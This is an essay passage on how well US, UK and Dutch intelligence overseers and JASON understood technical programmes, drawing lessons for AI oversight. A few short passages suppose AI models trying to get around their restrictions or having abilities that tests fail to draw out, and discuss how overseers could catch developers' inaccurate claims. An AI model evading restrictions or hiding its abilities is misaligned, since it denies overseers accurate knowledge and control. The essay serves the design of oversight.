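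It is harder to say whether Rockefeller objected in person. He wrote that he wanted to "reiterate" his concern, which suggests that he had already voiced it, but Roberts's memory contradicts this. Accounts also seem to differ on how often the White House had briefed him. His staff told UPI that he first heard of the programme on the day he wrote the letter. An official list of briefings puts his first in January 2003 and shows five before the programme became public. If the list is right, he attended one briefing before the day he wrote the letter and three more afterwards.

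To legislate, he would have had to write a bill about something he could not describe and persuade colleagues who could not know why it mattered. But he might have used the debate over Total Information Awareness, so Roberts is partly right.

None of Roberts's suggestions would have given Rockefeller an engineer, or a lawyer whose job was to check the programme. Talking to the others might not have helped much either. Harman had a law degree and Porter Goss, the House chairman, was a former CIA officer, but neither appears to have seen the legal problem. Officials had assured Harman that the programme was lawful and that senior Justice Department officials reviewed it every 45 to 60 days.

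Harman's account of what happened next is the best evidence for Rockefeller's side. President Bush confirmed the programme in a radio address on 17 December 2005, which freed her to ask for advice. That same day she phoned a former general counsel of the CIA. She says the call gave her her first inkling that the programme did not comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law that requires a court order for this kind of wiretap. She had been attending briefings for almost three years. One conversation with a specialist seems to have taught her more about the law than all those briefings had, although her story is convenient for a politician in her position, and the newspaper had by then given her new facts to ask about.

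On 10 March 2004 the White House briefed the full Gang of Eight on the programme for the first time, because the Justice Department was refusing to approve its renewal. According to Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, the leaders rejected emergency legislation but recommended continuing the programme. Rockefeller called this account untruthful. Nancy Pelosi's spokesman said that most of those present had supported continuing but that she had not. The White House was asking eight legislators to take sides in a legal dispute inside the government, at a few hours' notice and without lawyers of their own.

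Other leaders complained mainly about access. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, who led the Senate Democrats in turn, told CBS News that their briefings had left out important details. Bob Graham, Rockefeller's predecessor on the committee, recalled hearing about a change in electronic surveillance that "seemed fairly mechanical". The briefers may have withheld the important part, or described it in technical terms that made a large policy change sound routine. Rockefeller told The Washington Times (2005) that the administration had failed in its legal duty to inform Congress fully.

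Rockefeller did object publicly to another secret programme. In 2004 he spoke on the Senate floor against a classified satellite project, as the political scientist Amy Zegart recounts in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. Its cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. This time the intelligence committee agreed with him. It had voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel the project, but the Appropriations Committee funded it anyway. The two cases are not fully comparable, because opposing a wasteful satellite was politically much safer than opposing a counterterrorism programme two years after 9/11. Still, I suspect that having colleagues and staff who could study the satellite made it easier for him to be confident in his objections.

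### Members, staff and term limits

Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves until the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. The senators who drafted the Senate committee's founding resolution asked the CIA for confidential comments on it. According to The Cipher Brief's *How We Got SSCI with a Little Help from CIA*, the draft required the CIA's director to keep the committee informed of "all" intelligence activities, and CIA officials objected that no director could know of them all. Senate staff explained that they wanted to hear about the "sensitive, hot, unusual" ones and agreed to drop "all". The compromise was sensible, but it left the agency to decide which activities were unusual.

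Zegart compared the intelligence committees with others in Congress:

| Measure | Intelligence | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| Members with experience in the field | 2 of all 535 members of Congress in 2009–10 had worked for an intelligence agency | Typically a third or more of armed services members had military experience |
| Senate members who served ten years or longer, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
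| House members who served ten years or longer, 1975–2008 | 5% | Armed Services 32%, Banking 23% |
| Full-time Senate committee staff, 1977 to 2007 | Fell from 40 to 34 | Armed Services grew by 59%; Banking stayed about the same |
| House hearings in 2005, open and closed | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Foreign Affairs 104 |

The short tenures are partly deliberate. House Rule X has long limited most members of the intelligence committee to four two-year Congresses out of any six in a row, with an exception for the chair and the senior minority member. The Senate voted to end its eight-year limit in October 2004, when it passed Resolution 445. The change took effect with the new Congress the following January, which is probably why Zegart dates it to 2005. Graham told her that learning the basics usually took half of a senator's eight years.

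Members also read less than one might hope. They have to read classified documents in a secure room, and one committee staffer guessed that fewer than half of members ever came in to do it. Their personal staff can rarely help, because few hold clearances and those clearances are usually too low.

There seems to be no public count of how many of the committees' own staff have technical training. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported having three full-time auditors in 1999 and 2000 for all the agencies it oversaw. They completed three in-depth reviews in that time and helped with several other investigations.

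Many of the staff come from the agencies. McClatchy found that most of them had apparently quit their intelligence jobs and were not on loan. A former employee knows what an agency calls things and where it keeps its records, which matters a great deal when officials answer narrowly. In the R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill*, Mieke Eoyang, a former House committee staff member, compares questioning officials to "a game of 20 questions". They would answer only if a member asked precisely the right question, and might otherwise reply that they didn't do that "under that authority". She also worried about staff who had favourite programmes and contractors, and about those who later went back to work for an agency.

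Congress has a larger pool of investigators in the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, but has made little use of them to oversee intelligence. At the time of Zegart's essay, about 1,000 of the office's employees held Top Secret clearances and 73 could see the most restricted intelligence. The intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had kept the office from auditing the CIA for more than forty years. Agencies also tend to doubt that outsiders could understand their work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) lists this doubt among the reasons they distrust Congress, along with fear of leaks and political misuse.

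### Why members have little reason to learn

Zegart attributes most of this to elections. A senator from Iowa has to know about farming, because farmers vote there and their lobbyists supply free information. No state has a comparable number of voters who care about intelligence. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4% dealt with foreign policy, and secrecy keeps even satellite manufacturers from lobbying openly. Members also can't tell voters what they achieved on the committee. In Zegart's view, term limits survive because they let members move to assignments that help them win elections.

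She also argues that oversight would probably not improve much even if the executive branch briefed Congress immediately and fully on everything, because a briefing is only as good as the questions members ask, and good questions take expertise.

One obvious defence of term limits is that they stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart gives a good reply, which is that Congress has never applied this logic to the armed services committees, which face the same danger. But her own explanation, that the limits were useful to members, doesn't easily explain why senators gave them up. They did so soon after the 9/11 Commission had severely criticised congressional oversight, so perhaps public pressure can sometimes outweigh the ordinary incentives.

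Her figures have limits too, and she acknowledges some of them. Hearing counts omit informal work, and the Senate committee held more than 250 off-the-record briefings in 1999 and 2000, compared with 57 oversight hearings. Experience in an intelligence agency is a poor measure of technical understanding. Goss, for example, had run agents for the CIA, which would not have taught him how the NSA filtered internet traffic.

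The electoral explanation may fit AI less well. Voters have heard of AI, its industry is concentrated in a few places, and many groups lobby about it, so some members have more reason to learn about AI than they ever had to learn about spy satellites. But once the work is classified, they would again be unable to tell anyone how they had used that knowledge.

### Twenty-two experts at the NSA

In 1997 the Senate Intelligence Committee sought outside expertise by setting up a Technical Advisory Group of 22 people from the private sector, many of whom had never worked in intelligence, according to its *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1999 for the Intelligence Activities* (1998). They were unpaid volunteers from fields including computing, telecommunications, satellites and physics. Seymour Hersh (1999), in *The Intelligence Gap*, names George Spix of Microsoft, Bran Ferren of Disney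 and Lowell Wood, a nuclear-weapons physicist at a government laboratory. The committee got them full clearances and access to many of the most sensitive parts of the NSA's headquarters.

The group reviewed the NSA's operations and research and reported in 1998. To keep up with daily demands for intelligence on a shrinking budget, the agency had put off modernising its equipment for years. Meanwhile, communications were moving from radio to fibre-optic cable and from plain text to encryption. The group seriously doubted that the NSA could adapt. One official involved told Hersh that they had warned the agency it would "go deaf" within ten years unless it completely changed how it collected intelligence.

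The same official said the agency routinely told Congress that it was fine and did not need to change. He said that in secret testimony in 1999, the deputy director, Barbara McNamara, talked about the drug traffickers the NSA had helped to catch. Those successes may well have been real, but a legislator would have had trouble seeing that they revealed little about whether the agency could still collect intelligence in ten years. The specialists knew where telecommunications was heading because they worked in the industry.

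The group's skill mattered most here, but it would have been useless without access to the NSA's plans and research. Hersh's most colourful quotations come from anonymous officials, but the committee's published account supports the main finding. The group's advice was also fairly easy to accept because it meant giving the NSA more money. The committee made rebuilding the agency its top priority and moved funds to it from other programmes.

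The committee then sent the group back. In spring 2000 the group was more optimistic, because the NSA's new director, Michael Hayden, had begun an ambitious modernisation. Much of that effort became Trailblazer, a system for sorting digital communications, which cost at least $1.2 billion and did not work. The experts had been right about what was wrong with the NSA, but they would have had to stay and follow the work to judge whether a particular fix would succeed.

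### Diane Roark's questions

Diane Roark monitored Trailblazer for the House committee. Frontline's *Diane Roark* describes her as a top member of the committee's staff from 1985 to 2002. She thought the NSA was wasting a great deal of money, and told Willamette Week (*Who's Listening to Diane Roark?*) that she "got really tough" with its officials, who hated her for it. She favoured ThinThread, a rival system that NSA employees had developed cheaply and that, she says, encrypted Americans' personal information. Hayden chose Trailblazer over ThinThread a few months before the 9/11 attacks.

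Roark had spent years getting to know people inside the NSA. *Diane Roark Talks NSA Retribution* (2012) mentions William Binney, a mathematician who led the ThinThread team. These contacts gave her something close to the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe, and they had no obligation to repeat the agency's official account. They told her about the warrantless surveillance in February 2002, seventeen months before Rockefeller, who far outranked her, wrote his letter.

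She took it to the committee's leaders and to Hayden, and asked why the NSA had dropped the protections for Americans. She recalls Hayden answering, "We had the power." The surveillance continued. The Intercept's *When CIA and NSA Workers Blow the Whistle Congress Plays Deaf* (2016) recounts that Binney and his colleagues had also approached the House committee about ThinThread. When nothing came of it, they complained to the Defense Department, whose inspector general later found that the NSA was spending inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital traffic available to it.

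Most of this story comes from Roark and the people who built ThinThread, who naturally thought it was the better system. Some of them believe it could have prevented the 9/11 attacks, but nobody can test that. Trailblazer did fail, however, and the warrantless programme did exist.

Time, persistence and sources who trusted her made the difference for Roark, but she suffered for it. McNamara, the same deputy director, complained that she was intrusive, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Diane Roark and the Drama of Intelligence Oversight* (2011) repeated the criticism. Its correction, *Another Word on Diane Roark and Intelligence Oversight*, said that such intrusiveness was probably a virtue. In 2007 FBI agents searched her home while looking for the source of the leak to The New York Times, but prosecutors never charged her.

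An overseer of AI could try to build similar contacts among a developer's researchers, but this would be slow and would depend on researchers being willing to talk. Roark's experience also shows that a well-informed staff member can achieve little if the committee members she works for do not act.

### Reading six million pages

The Senate committee's study of the CIA's interrogation programme needed hardly any technical skill. For four years the CIA had briefed only the committee's chair and vice chair on the programme, and it briefed the other members in September 2006, hours before President Bush revealed it to the public. In April 2007 Hayden, by then director of the CIA, described the programme to the committee in detail.

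That December, The New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Hayden offered the committee the written cables about those sessions as a substitute. Rockefeller, now the chairman, sent two staff members, who read the cables on nights and weekends for many months. They found that the CIA had treated its prisoners far more harshly than it had told the committee.

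In March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 for a full investigation. The CIA made its staff work in a building the agency had leased in Virginia, and had contractors read every document before handing it over. More than six million pages arrived without an index, and the committee's staff had to ask for a search tool. Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, led the work. The committee approved a study of more than 6,700 pages in December 2012 and published a summary two years later.

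The CIA had often defended harsh interrogation by listing plots it had stopped and terrorists it had caught. The staff traced 20 of the most prominent examples through the agency's own records to see what it had known and when. They concluded that all 20 were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases the CIA had obtained the information before it used the harsh techniques, or from another source. The staff also compared Hayden's 2007 testimony with the records, claim by claim, and found much of it inaccurate.

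The CIA accepted some of the criticism but denied that it had systematically misled Congress, and insisted that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the study. They objected that the staff had interviewed nobody, which the Democrats blamed on a criminal investigation then under way. Interviews might have explained some of the discrepancies, but they could not have changed the dates on the cables.

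The staff needed a great many documents and a lot of time to understand the programme. It had been over for almost four years when they finished.

Similar work could catch some false claims about AI. If a briefer said that no model had tried to get around its restrictions, patient staff could look for counterexamples in the incident reports. They would have more trouble checking a claim that a test had drawn out a model's full ability, because the records might not contradict it even if it were false. A developer's logs may also be so long that only another model can get through them, whereas CIA officers wrote their cables for other people to read.

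### How much detail should a committee ask for?

An article in Just Security on the intelligence agencies' use of AI argues that the committees already ask for too much detail, and that more of it does not help them understand a programme. It recommends that they act more like a company's board of directors, which advises on strategy and does not expect to see every document. It also argues that the usual measures of cost and schedule suit AI badly, because developers often go back and change direction, and a failed experiment can be useful.

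The paper's suggestions about expertise are more persuasive. Most committee staff follow a particular agency, often alone, and cannot understand everything it does. If the committees organised staff by subject, one person could learn about AI properly and follow it across all the agencies. Another of the paper's suggestions is to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress impartial technical advice until Congress closed it in 1995. But a subject specialist would have less time to build the kind of contacts inside one agency that Roark relied on.

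The comparison with a board works best when the overseers already have good reason to trust the managers. In April 2007 the Senate committee received roughly what a board would expect, a long account of the interrogation programme from the director. Its staff learned how much of the account was wrong only by reading the cables.

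## Did judges and watchdog bodies with technical advisers do better?

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the NSA and other agencies may carry out many kinds of surveillance. Its eleven members are ordinary federal trial judges, whom the Chief Justice appoints to single seven-year terms (Patel and Koreh, *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, 2022). For most of its history, the court heard only the government's side. Staff lawyers helped the judges by phoning the government with questions and then writing up the weaknesses of each application (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, 2013).

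These judges knew no more about computer networks than the legislators on the intelligence committees, but they could demand written answers under oath and refuse to approve the programme, while a senator could only complain about a vague briefing.

### The alert list

In May 2006 the court first ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily copies of their call records, which show who called whom but not what they said. Nearly all the records were of people who weren't suspected of anything, so the court let the NSA search them only with phone numbers for which it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups.

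The NSA already had an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and every day it automatically compared the list with the incoming records. In August 2006 it told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that all the foreign ones had met the standard. This description was wrong, but the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report until December 2008. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had been through the required check. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), by Judge Reggie Walton, reconstructs how this happened.

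An NSA lawyer had drafted the description and sent it to colleagues, asking them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". Those who knew the programme did not correct it. The NSA later said that its lawyers and operations staff had never fully understood each other's use of terms in the report. Some staff apparently believed that the court's restrictions covered only "archived" data, records that had reached certain databases. Walton thought this reading "strains credulity", since the NSA itself decided when to archive a record.

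Malcolm Howard, the judge who received the first report, did roughly what a conscientious layman would do. He read its 18 pages the day he got them or the day after, and at a hearing he asked the NSA's witness to affirm that they were true and accurate. The witness may have believed they were. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, later told the court that in 2006 "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Walton concluded that this was evidently still true in February 2009, and that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was obeying the court.

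A technical adviser who had only read the report would probably have missed the error too, because the report described a process that made sense. Someone with access to the list could have found the error by counting the approved numbers, which takes no expertise. Justice Department lawyers eventually found it. They attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 and emailed the same day to check that they had understood how the alert list worked, according to the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009). They knew the court's rules well and had just heard someone describe the real system.

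Other violations were harder to see from outside. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked. The NSA changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version, and two others then searched for 280 unchecked numbers even though the change was fully in place. In February 2009 the NSA discovered that another tool had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since 2006.

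The government asked Walton to accept its newest technical safeguards as sufficient. He refused, and ordered the government to file a sworn statement that any technical fix had been tested and worked. The NSA could go on collecting records, but it could search them for intelligence only with the court's permission in each case, or to deal with an imminent threat to life. This was a good response to a problem he could not investigate himself, but it left the testing to the NSA. The agency's full review of the system did not end the trouble. The NSA reported several more cases of mishandled data that September (Homan and Kincaid, 2014).

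### Ten transactions in a sample of 50,440

The court's other well-known technical case concerned Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The court approves the rules for choosing targets and for handling what the NSA collects. Most of the material came from internet companies. The NSA took the rest from traffic crossing the internet, a method known as upstream collection. The court understood that the NSA's devices picked out individual messages to, from or about a target.

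On 2 May 2011 the government told the court in a letter of "clarification" that the devices actually captured whole "transactions". These are bundles of data, such as a webmail inbox loading on a screen, that might contain many messages, most of them unrelated to the target. The NSA had been collecting them since before the court first approved the programme in 2008. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, Judge John Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

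Bates particularly wanted to know how many "wholly domestic" messages the NSA was collecting, meaning those whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. The law forbids the NSA to collect these intentionally, and the government had claimed that the NSA had never found one in its upstream collection. After two rounds of written questions and a meeting at which the court said it still had serious concerns, NSA staff examined by hand a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the more than 13.25 million the NSA had collected in the first half of the year.

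About 90% of the transactions in the sample contained a single message. Of the 5,081 that contained several, ten included at least one wholly domestic message. The NSA estimated from this that it had collected between 996 and 4,965 such transactions in six months, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year. The range is wide because it is based on only ten cases. The U.S. government's *Govt Letter to FISC with Additional Information re 702* (2011) gives a 95% confidence level for the sample's conclusions taken together.

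The court noticed that the reviewers had stopped looking at a transaction as soon as they saw that it held only one message. Such a message could be domestic as well, for instance if it mentioned a target and happened to travel through a foreign server. The NSA looked again and offered no estimate, but said the proportion should be no higher than among the transactions with several messages. Bates therefore worked out an upper figure himself:

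- 10 out of 5,081 is 0.197%.
- 90% of 13.25 million is 11,925,000 transactions with a single message.
- 0.197% of those is about 23,000 in six months, or 46,000 a year.

The court's figure is several times the NSA's estimate. The arithmetic is easy, and the court's contribution was to ask about the transactions that nobody had counted. The figure still depends on the NSA's assurance about the proportion, so it is a rough upper limit rather than a measurement.

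The reviewers also could not tell whether another 224 of the 5,081 transactions contained domestic messages, and the government wanted the court to presume that none did. Bates accepted that the number was probably small but would not assume it was zero. If just one in twenty of them had contained domestic messages, the count in the sample would have risen from ten to 21. A statistician might have pressed him to give a range for this number too.

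The estimate changed the ruling in two ways. The government had argued that it collected domestic messages unintentionally when its filters failed. Bates replied that the collection was intentional, because the devices were working as designed and, after the sample, the government knew what they would collect. But this did not make the rules for choosing targets unlawful, because the law covers only messages *known* to be domestic at the moment of collection, and the devices could not identify them.

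The numbers mattered more when Bates ruled on how the NSA handled the messages after collecting them. The NSA planned to keep most of these mixed transactions for at least five years without marking them, and its analysts had to check only the parts they wanted to use. The government stressed that protected messages were a tiny share of some 26.5 million transactions a year. Bates answered that tens of thousands of protected messages was still a very large number, and he ruled that the handling rules violated both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment. He suggested remedies such as marking the transactions, deleting them sooner, or restricting them to specially trained analysts. The government amended its rules, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court then approved them.

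So Judge Bates made a lot of progress without a technical adviser, partly because he could keep asking questions. He extended his own deadline three times, though the delay did little harm to the NSA, which could go on collecting in the meantime. But the court learned of the problem only because the government told it, three years late. A network engineer might well have asked in 2008 how the devices could tell where one message ended and the next began. Bates also had to accept the government's word that the NSA could not avoid collecting the unrelated messages, a claim an engineer might have wanted to test.

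Even his opinion contains a small slip. It gives the share of the NSA's internet collection at issue as 5.4%, "40% of 9%". That would be 3.6%. The 5.4% is right, because 40% was the part that raised no problem and the other 60% was at issue. The mistake did no harm, but no outsider could point it out until the government declassified the opinion in August 2013. (The 9% needs care as well. Savage (2017), in *Don’t cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers*, advised specialists to stop using it.)

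An overseer of an AI developer could ask for the same kind of sample from the developer's model transcripts. If the developer's staff say they have never seen a model do something, the overseer could ask whether they looked at a random sample and what they left out of the count.

### What the technical advisers added

After the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of the NSA's programmes in 2013, Congress gave the court outside advisers. Some other oversight bodies have brought in technical people.

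| Body | Technical people | Could they inspect systems themselves? | Public finding that depended on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court's outside advisers | At least three of the ten eligible in August 2026 | No. They see material the court considers relevant | None known |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | One of five members from 2018 to January 2025, and an adviser in 2016 | The board could demand records and interviews, but did not run the systems | None clearly credited to them |
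| UK Technology Advisory Panel | A handful of scientists and engineers | The power to demand access to systems belongs to the commissioners they advise | None known |
| Dutch review board (TIB) | One of three members | No. The board judged written requests | None known, as individual decisions are secret |

Without public findings, outsiders have very little evidence that adding technical experts made these bodies better at catching errors. The experts may still have helped, since an adviser can persuade an agency to drop a bad plan before anyone writes a report about it.

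### Advisers the court rarely seems to use

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to appoint an adviser, called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), in cases with a novel or significant question of law, unless the court finds the appointment inappropriate. The court keeps a list of people who are eligible for access to classified information and whose qualifications "may lend legal or technical expertise", according to the law as quoted in the court's *FISC Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020).

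The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* listed ten people in August 2026. Ben Johnson and Wayne Chung are chief technology officers of security companies, and Robert T. Lee leads digital forensics at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. Jason Garman, who co-founded the company Kyrus, may be a fourth technical adviser. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists twelve people for 2023, including Ana Antón, a computer scientist who is no longer on the court's list.

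The court made seven appointments in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. They went to five people, none of them Johnson, Lee, Chung or Garman. Three of the five, Amy Jeffress, David Kris and Marc Zwillinger, are lawyers. The other two, W. Kirby Mayo and Steven Lane, were named without any description of their fields, so one of them may have been a technical adviser. The wording of the law probably explains some of this, because a novel question of *law* triggers the duty to appoint, and judges naturally turn to lawyers for that. The alert list would not obviously have qualified, because the court's order was clear enough and the system did not follow it.

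Patel and Koreh studied the first five years and found that advisers had little influence. The court mostly rejected the advisers' arguments, and in several important cases it appointed no adviser. It forced the government to make changes only when overwhelming evidence showed that the agencies had broken the rules. Patel and Koreh do credit the advisers with making judges answer civil-liberties arguments in opinions that the public could later read. Their study mainly concerns legal arguments, so it is a poor test of what an engineer could have done.

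A later case came closer to a technical question. In February 2022 the court gave itself more time to hear from its adviser and the government about a highly sensitive NSA technique, and the government amended its request the next month, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*. The technique is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the adviser contributed. In March 2021, in an earlier round of the same review, the court had appointed Laura Donohue, a law professor (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2022).

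Since April 2024 the court has also had to appoint an adviser for its reviews of Section 702, unless it finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. This should make advisers more common in those reviews, but the new duty doesn't require any of them to have technical expertise.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its members hold clearances and, unlike a court, it can choose its own subjects. In 2009 the NSA cited 275 reports to the FBI, which had led to three preliminary investigations, and Walton asked the government whether this justified collecting so many people's phone records. The board addressed that question in its most famous finding, reporting in January 2014 that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had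 made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

All five board members at the time were lawyers. They reached this conclusion by checking the government's success stories one at a time, much as Senate staff did with the CIA's claims about interrogation, and the work required little engineering. The board added technical experts later. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, became its first technology scholar in 2016, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, joined as a member in 2018.

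In 2020 the board reported on the smaller phone-records programme that had replaced the original. The phone companies had sent the NSA records it had no authority to receive, and the NSA had deleted years of data in response and eventually shut the programme down. Felten's background presumably helped the board explain what had gone wrong, but the NSA had found the fault itself.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, including Felten, its only computer scientist. One Republican, Beth Williams, remained. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without one it could not issue findings in its own name. Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May Walton, who was still a trial judge, ruled the removals unlawful, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold. Williams's term was due to end in January 2026.

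### Britain's panel of scientists

The United Kingdom has built technical advice into its oversight system more deliberately. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the intelligence agencies and the police with help from other judges and a staff of inspectors. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also requires a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the commissioner and ministers on how changing technology affects surveillance and how to use surveillance powers while intruding less on privacy. The panel's first chair was Bernard Silverman, a statistician who had been chief scientific adviser to the Home Office.

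This lets the judges consult scientists inside the secret system, which Bates could not do. But the panel's job is to advise, not to audit. The commissioner learned of the most serious failure of the period from MI5 itself, the domestic security service, which told him in February 2019 that it had been storing intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. Some of its staff had known of the risks for years, while MI5 kept assuring the judges who approved its warrants that the safeguards were sound. The commissioner sent inspectors and imposed conditions on new warrants, as Walton had done with the NSA. In both countries, judges approved a system that did not work as described and learned of the problem from the agency or the government's lawyers.

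### A technical member with a vote

The Dutch arrangement gave an engineer the most direct power. Since 2018 a three-member board, known as the TIB, has had to approve in advance the intelligence services' use of their most intrusive powers, such as hacking and tapping cables. The board can block an operation that a minister has already approved. Two members have been judges and the third a technical expert. The first expert was Ronald Prins, co-founder of the security company Fox-IT. Bert Hubert, founder of the internet software company PowerDNS, succeeded him.

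Hacking requests show why such a member might be useful. The services may want to enter a target's computer through someone else's system, or use a software flaw that criminals could learn about and exploit. Judges can weigh these risks against the operation's value, but they first need someone to tell them how large the risks are. Hubert could explain the risks as an equal with a vote, without waiting for the judges to realise they needed advice.

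Hubert resigned in September 2022 over a bill to speed up operations against countries with offensive hacking programmes, chiefly Russia and China. The bill would take the assessment of technical risks away from the board and move much of the checking to a different body, which would monitor operations while they were under way. Hubert said this would remove most of his job. Leaving also freed him to criticise the bill in public.

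The government had a serious argument for the bill. The services complained that hackers changed their methods and servers faster than the TIB could approve requests, and the bill gave the other watchdog, the CTIVD, power to stop an operation. The CTIVD can also inspect the services' systems directly, which the TIB could not. But the CTIVD's experts would usually see a risky technique only after the services had begun to use it. The law took effect in July 2024.

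## What has JASON been able to tell the government?

JASON consists almost entirely of scientists, whereas the secret courts and watchdog boards had a few technical people at most. According to *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?* (Mecklin, 2019), the physicist John Wheeler wanted a few dozen leading academics to give the US government frank advice, and the group began meeting in 1960. The first members were all physicists. Russell Hemley, one of the few members who publicly identify themselves, said in an interview carried by the public radio station WAMC that members' clearances let them work on any problem.

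JASON chooses its own members. They do most of their work in a summer session of six to eight weeks, when universities are out of term, though the Pentagon now expects at least four meetings a year. Agencies pay for studies through a standing Pentagon contract, which the non-profit company MITRE manages. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, quotes an official saying that any government agency can order a study under this contract. The CIA, the Census Bureau and the agency that runs spy satellites have done so.

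In 2002 JASON had about 50 members, including 19 biologists, chemists, engineers, computer specialists and other non-physicists, according to the Nautilus Institute. Its annual budget was $3.75 million. By May 2026 it had about 70 members, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* from HigherGov, which tracks government contracts. HigherGov also reports that the contract that began in 2021 had a ceiling of $47.0 million, of which agencies had committed $46.0 million by March 2026. That is roughly $9 million a year, which is little for advice on programmes that cost billions.

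The agency that pays for a report decides whether anyone else may read it. About half of JASON's reports are unclassified, according to *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. But agencies can withhold these too. For example, the Department of Agriculture refused to release one about estimating crop production.

Members pride themselves on "lemon detection", or finding the flaws in bad ideas. One such idea was "dense pack", a plan to put nuclear missiles close together, which the physicist Sidney Drell called "dunce pack". JASON has also reassured the government. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because JASON had concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing.

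### Will the plutonium last?

JASON's study of ageing plutonium shows its method unusually well, because much of the reasoning is public. A US nuclear weapon has a plutonium core, called a pit, which conventional explosives compress to start a nuclear explosion. This first stage, the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second. But about one plutonium atom in thirty thousand decays radioactively each year, and the fragments knock neighbouring atoms out of place and leave helium behind, as FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains. Over decades, this could crack or weaken the pit.

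The country's main pit factory had closed in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, assumed that pits last 45 years and wanted a new complex that could make 125 a year. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2006) says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman in early 2004 for a law requiring an independent review. JASON was chosen to do the review.

Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, had spent years studying how long the plutonium in them lasts. JASON's task was to check whether the laboratories' conclusions followed from their evidence, and it did not test any plutonium itself. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) describes briefings and meetings that ran from July 2004 to June 2006. NNSA set six questions. JASON answered four of them, about whether the research programme was sound, in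 earlier classified reports. The other two were whether the laboratories had found a defensible lifetime for each weapon and what they still needed to study.

The laboratories had three kinds of evidence:

- Records of past underground nuclear tests, in which the pits had been of various ages. Some of the measurements were accurate to within 1–3%.
- Experiments on old plutonium, and on plutonium mixed with a form that decays much faster. The mixture suffers many years' worth of damage in a short time, so it gives an early look at how pits will age.
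- Computer simulations of how a primary would perform if the properties of its plutonium changed.

One worry was that plutonium would swell as it aged, as metal parts in nuclear reactors can when radiation forms tiny cavities in them. Nobody had seen this in aged plutonium, but swelling can start after a delay, so this was only mildly reassuring. Hemley and colleagues found a better reason not to worry in the theory of crystals. In metals that swell, an extra atom forced into the crystal expands it by more than a missing atom shrinks it. Calculations for the plutonium used in most pits give the opposite result, so radiation damage should not create the kind of strain that cavities relieve. A layperson could have asked whether anyone had seen swelling, but would have struggled to judge this argument.

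To turn the physics into a lifetime, the laboratories compared a weapon's margin, M, with the total uncertainty, U. The margin is roughly how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs. A weapon passes its yearly certification if M is greater than U, and its lifetime T ends when ageing has made the two equal. In the simplest case, the margin starts at M₀ and falls by a known amount S each year, while the uncertainty stays at U₀. Then

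T = (M₀ − U₀) / S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and loses 0.05 of margin a year. It lasts 120 years, until its margin has fallen to 4. If the margin starts at only 5, the weapon lasts 20 years, and if another analyst puts the uncertainty at 4.5, that estimate drops to 10 years. Hemley and colleagues similarly warned that, for weapons with small margins, different ways of handling errors produce different lifetimes. The real calculation is harder because S is uncertain too.

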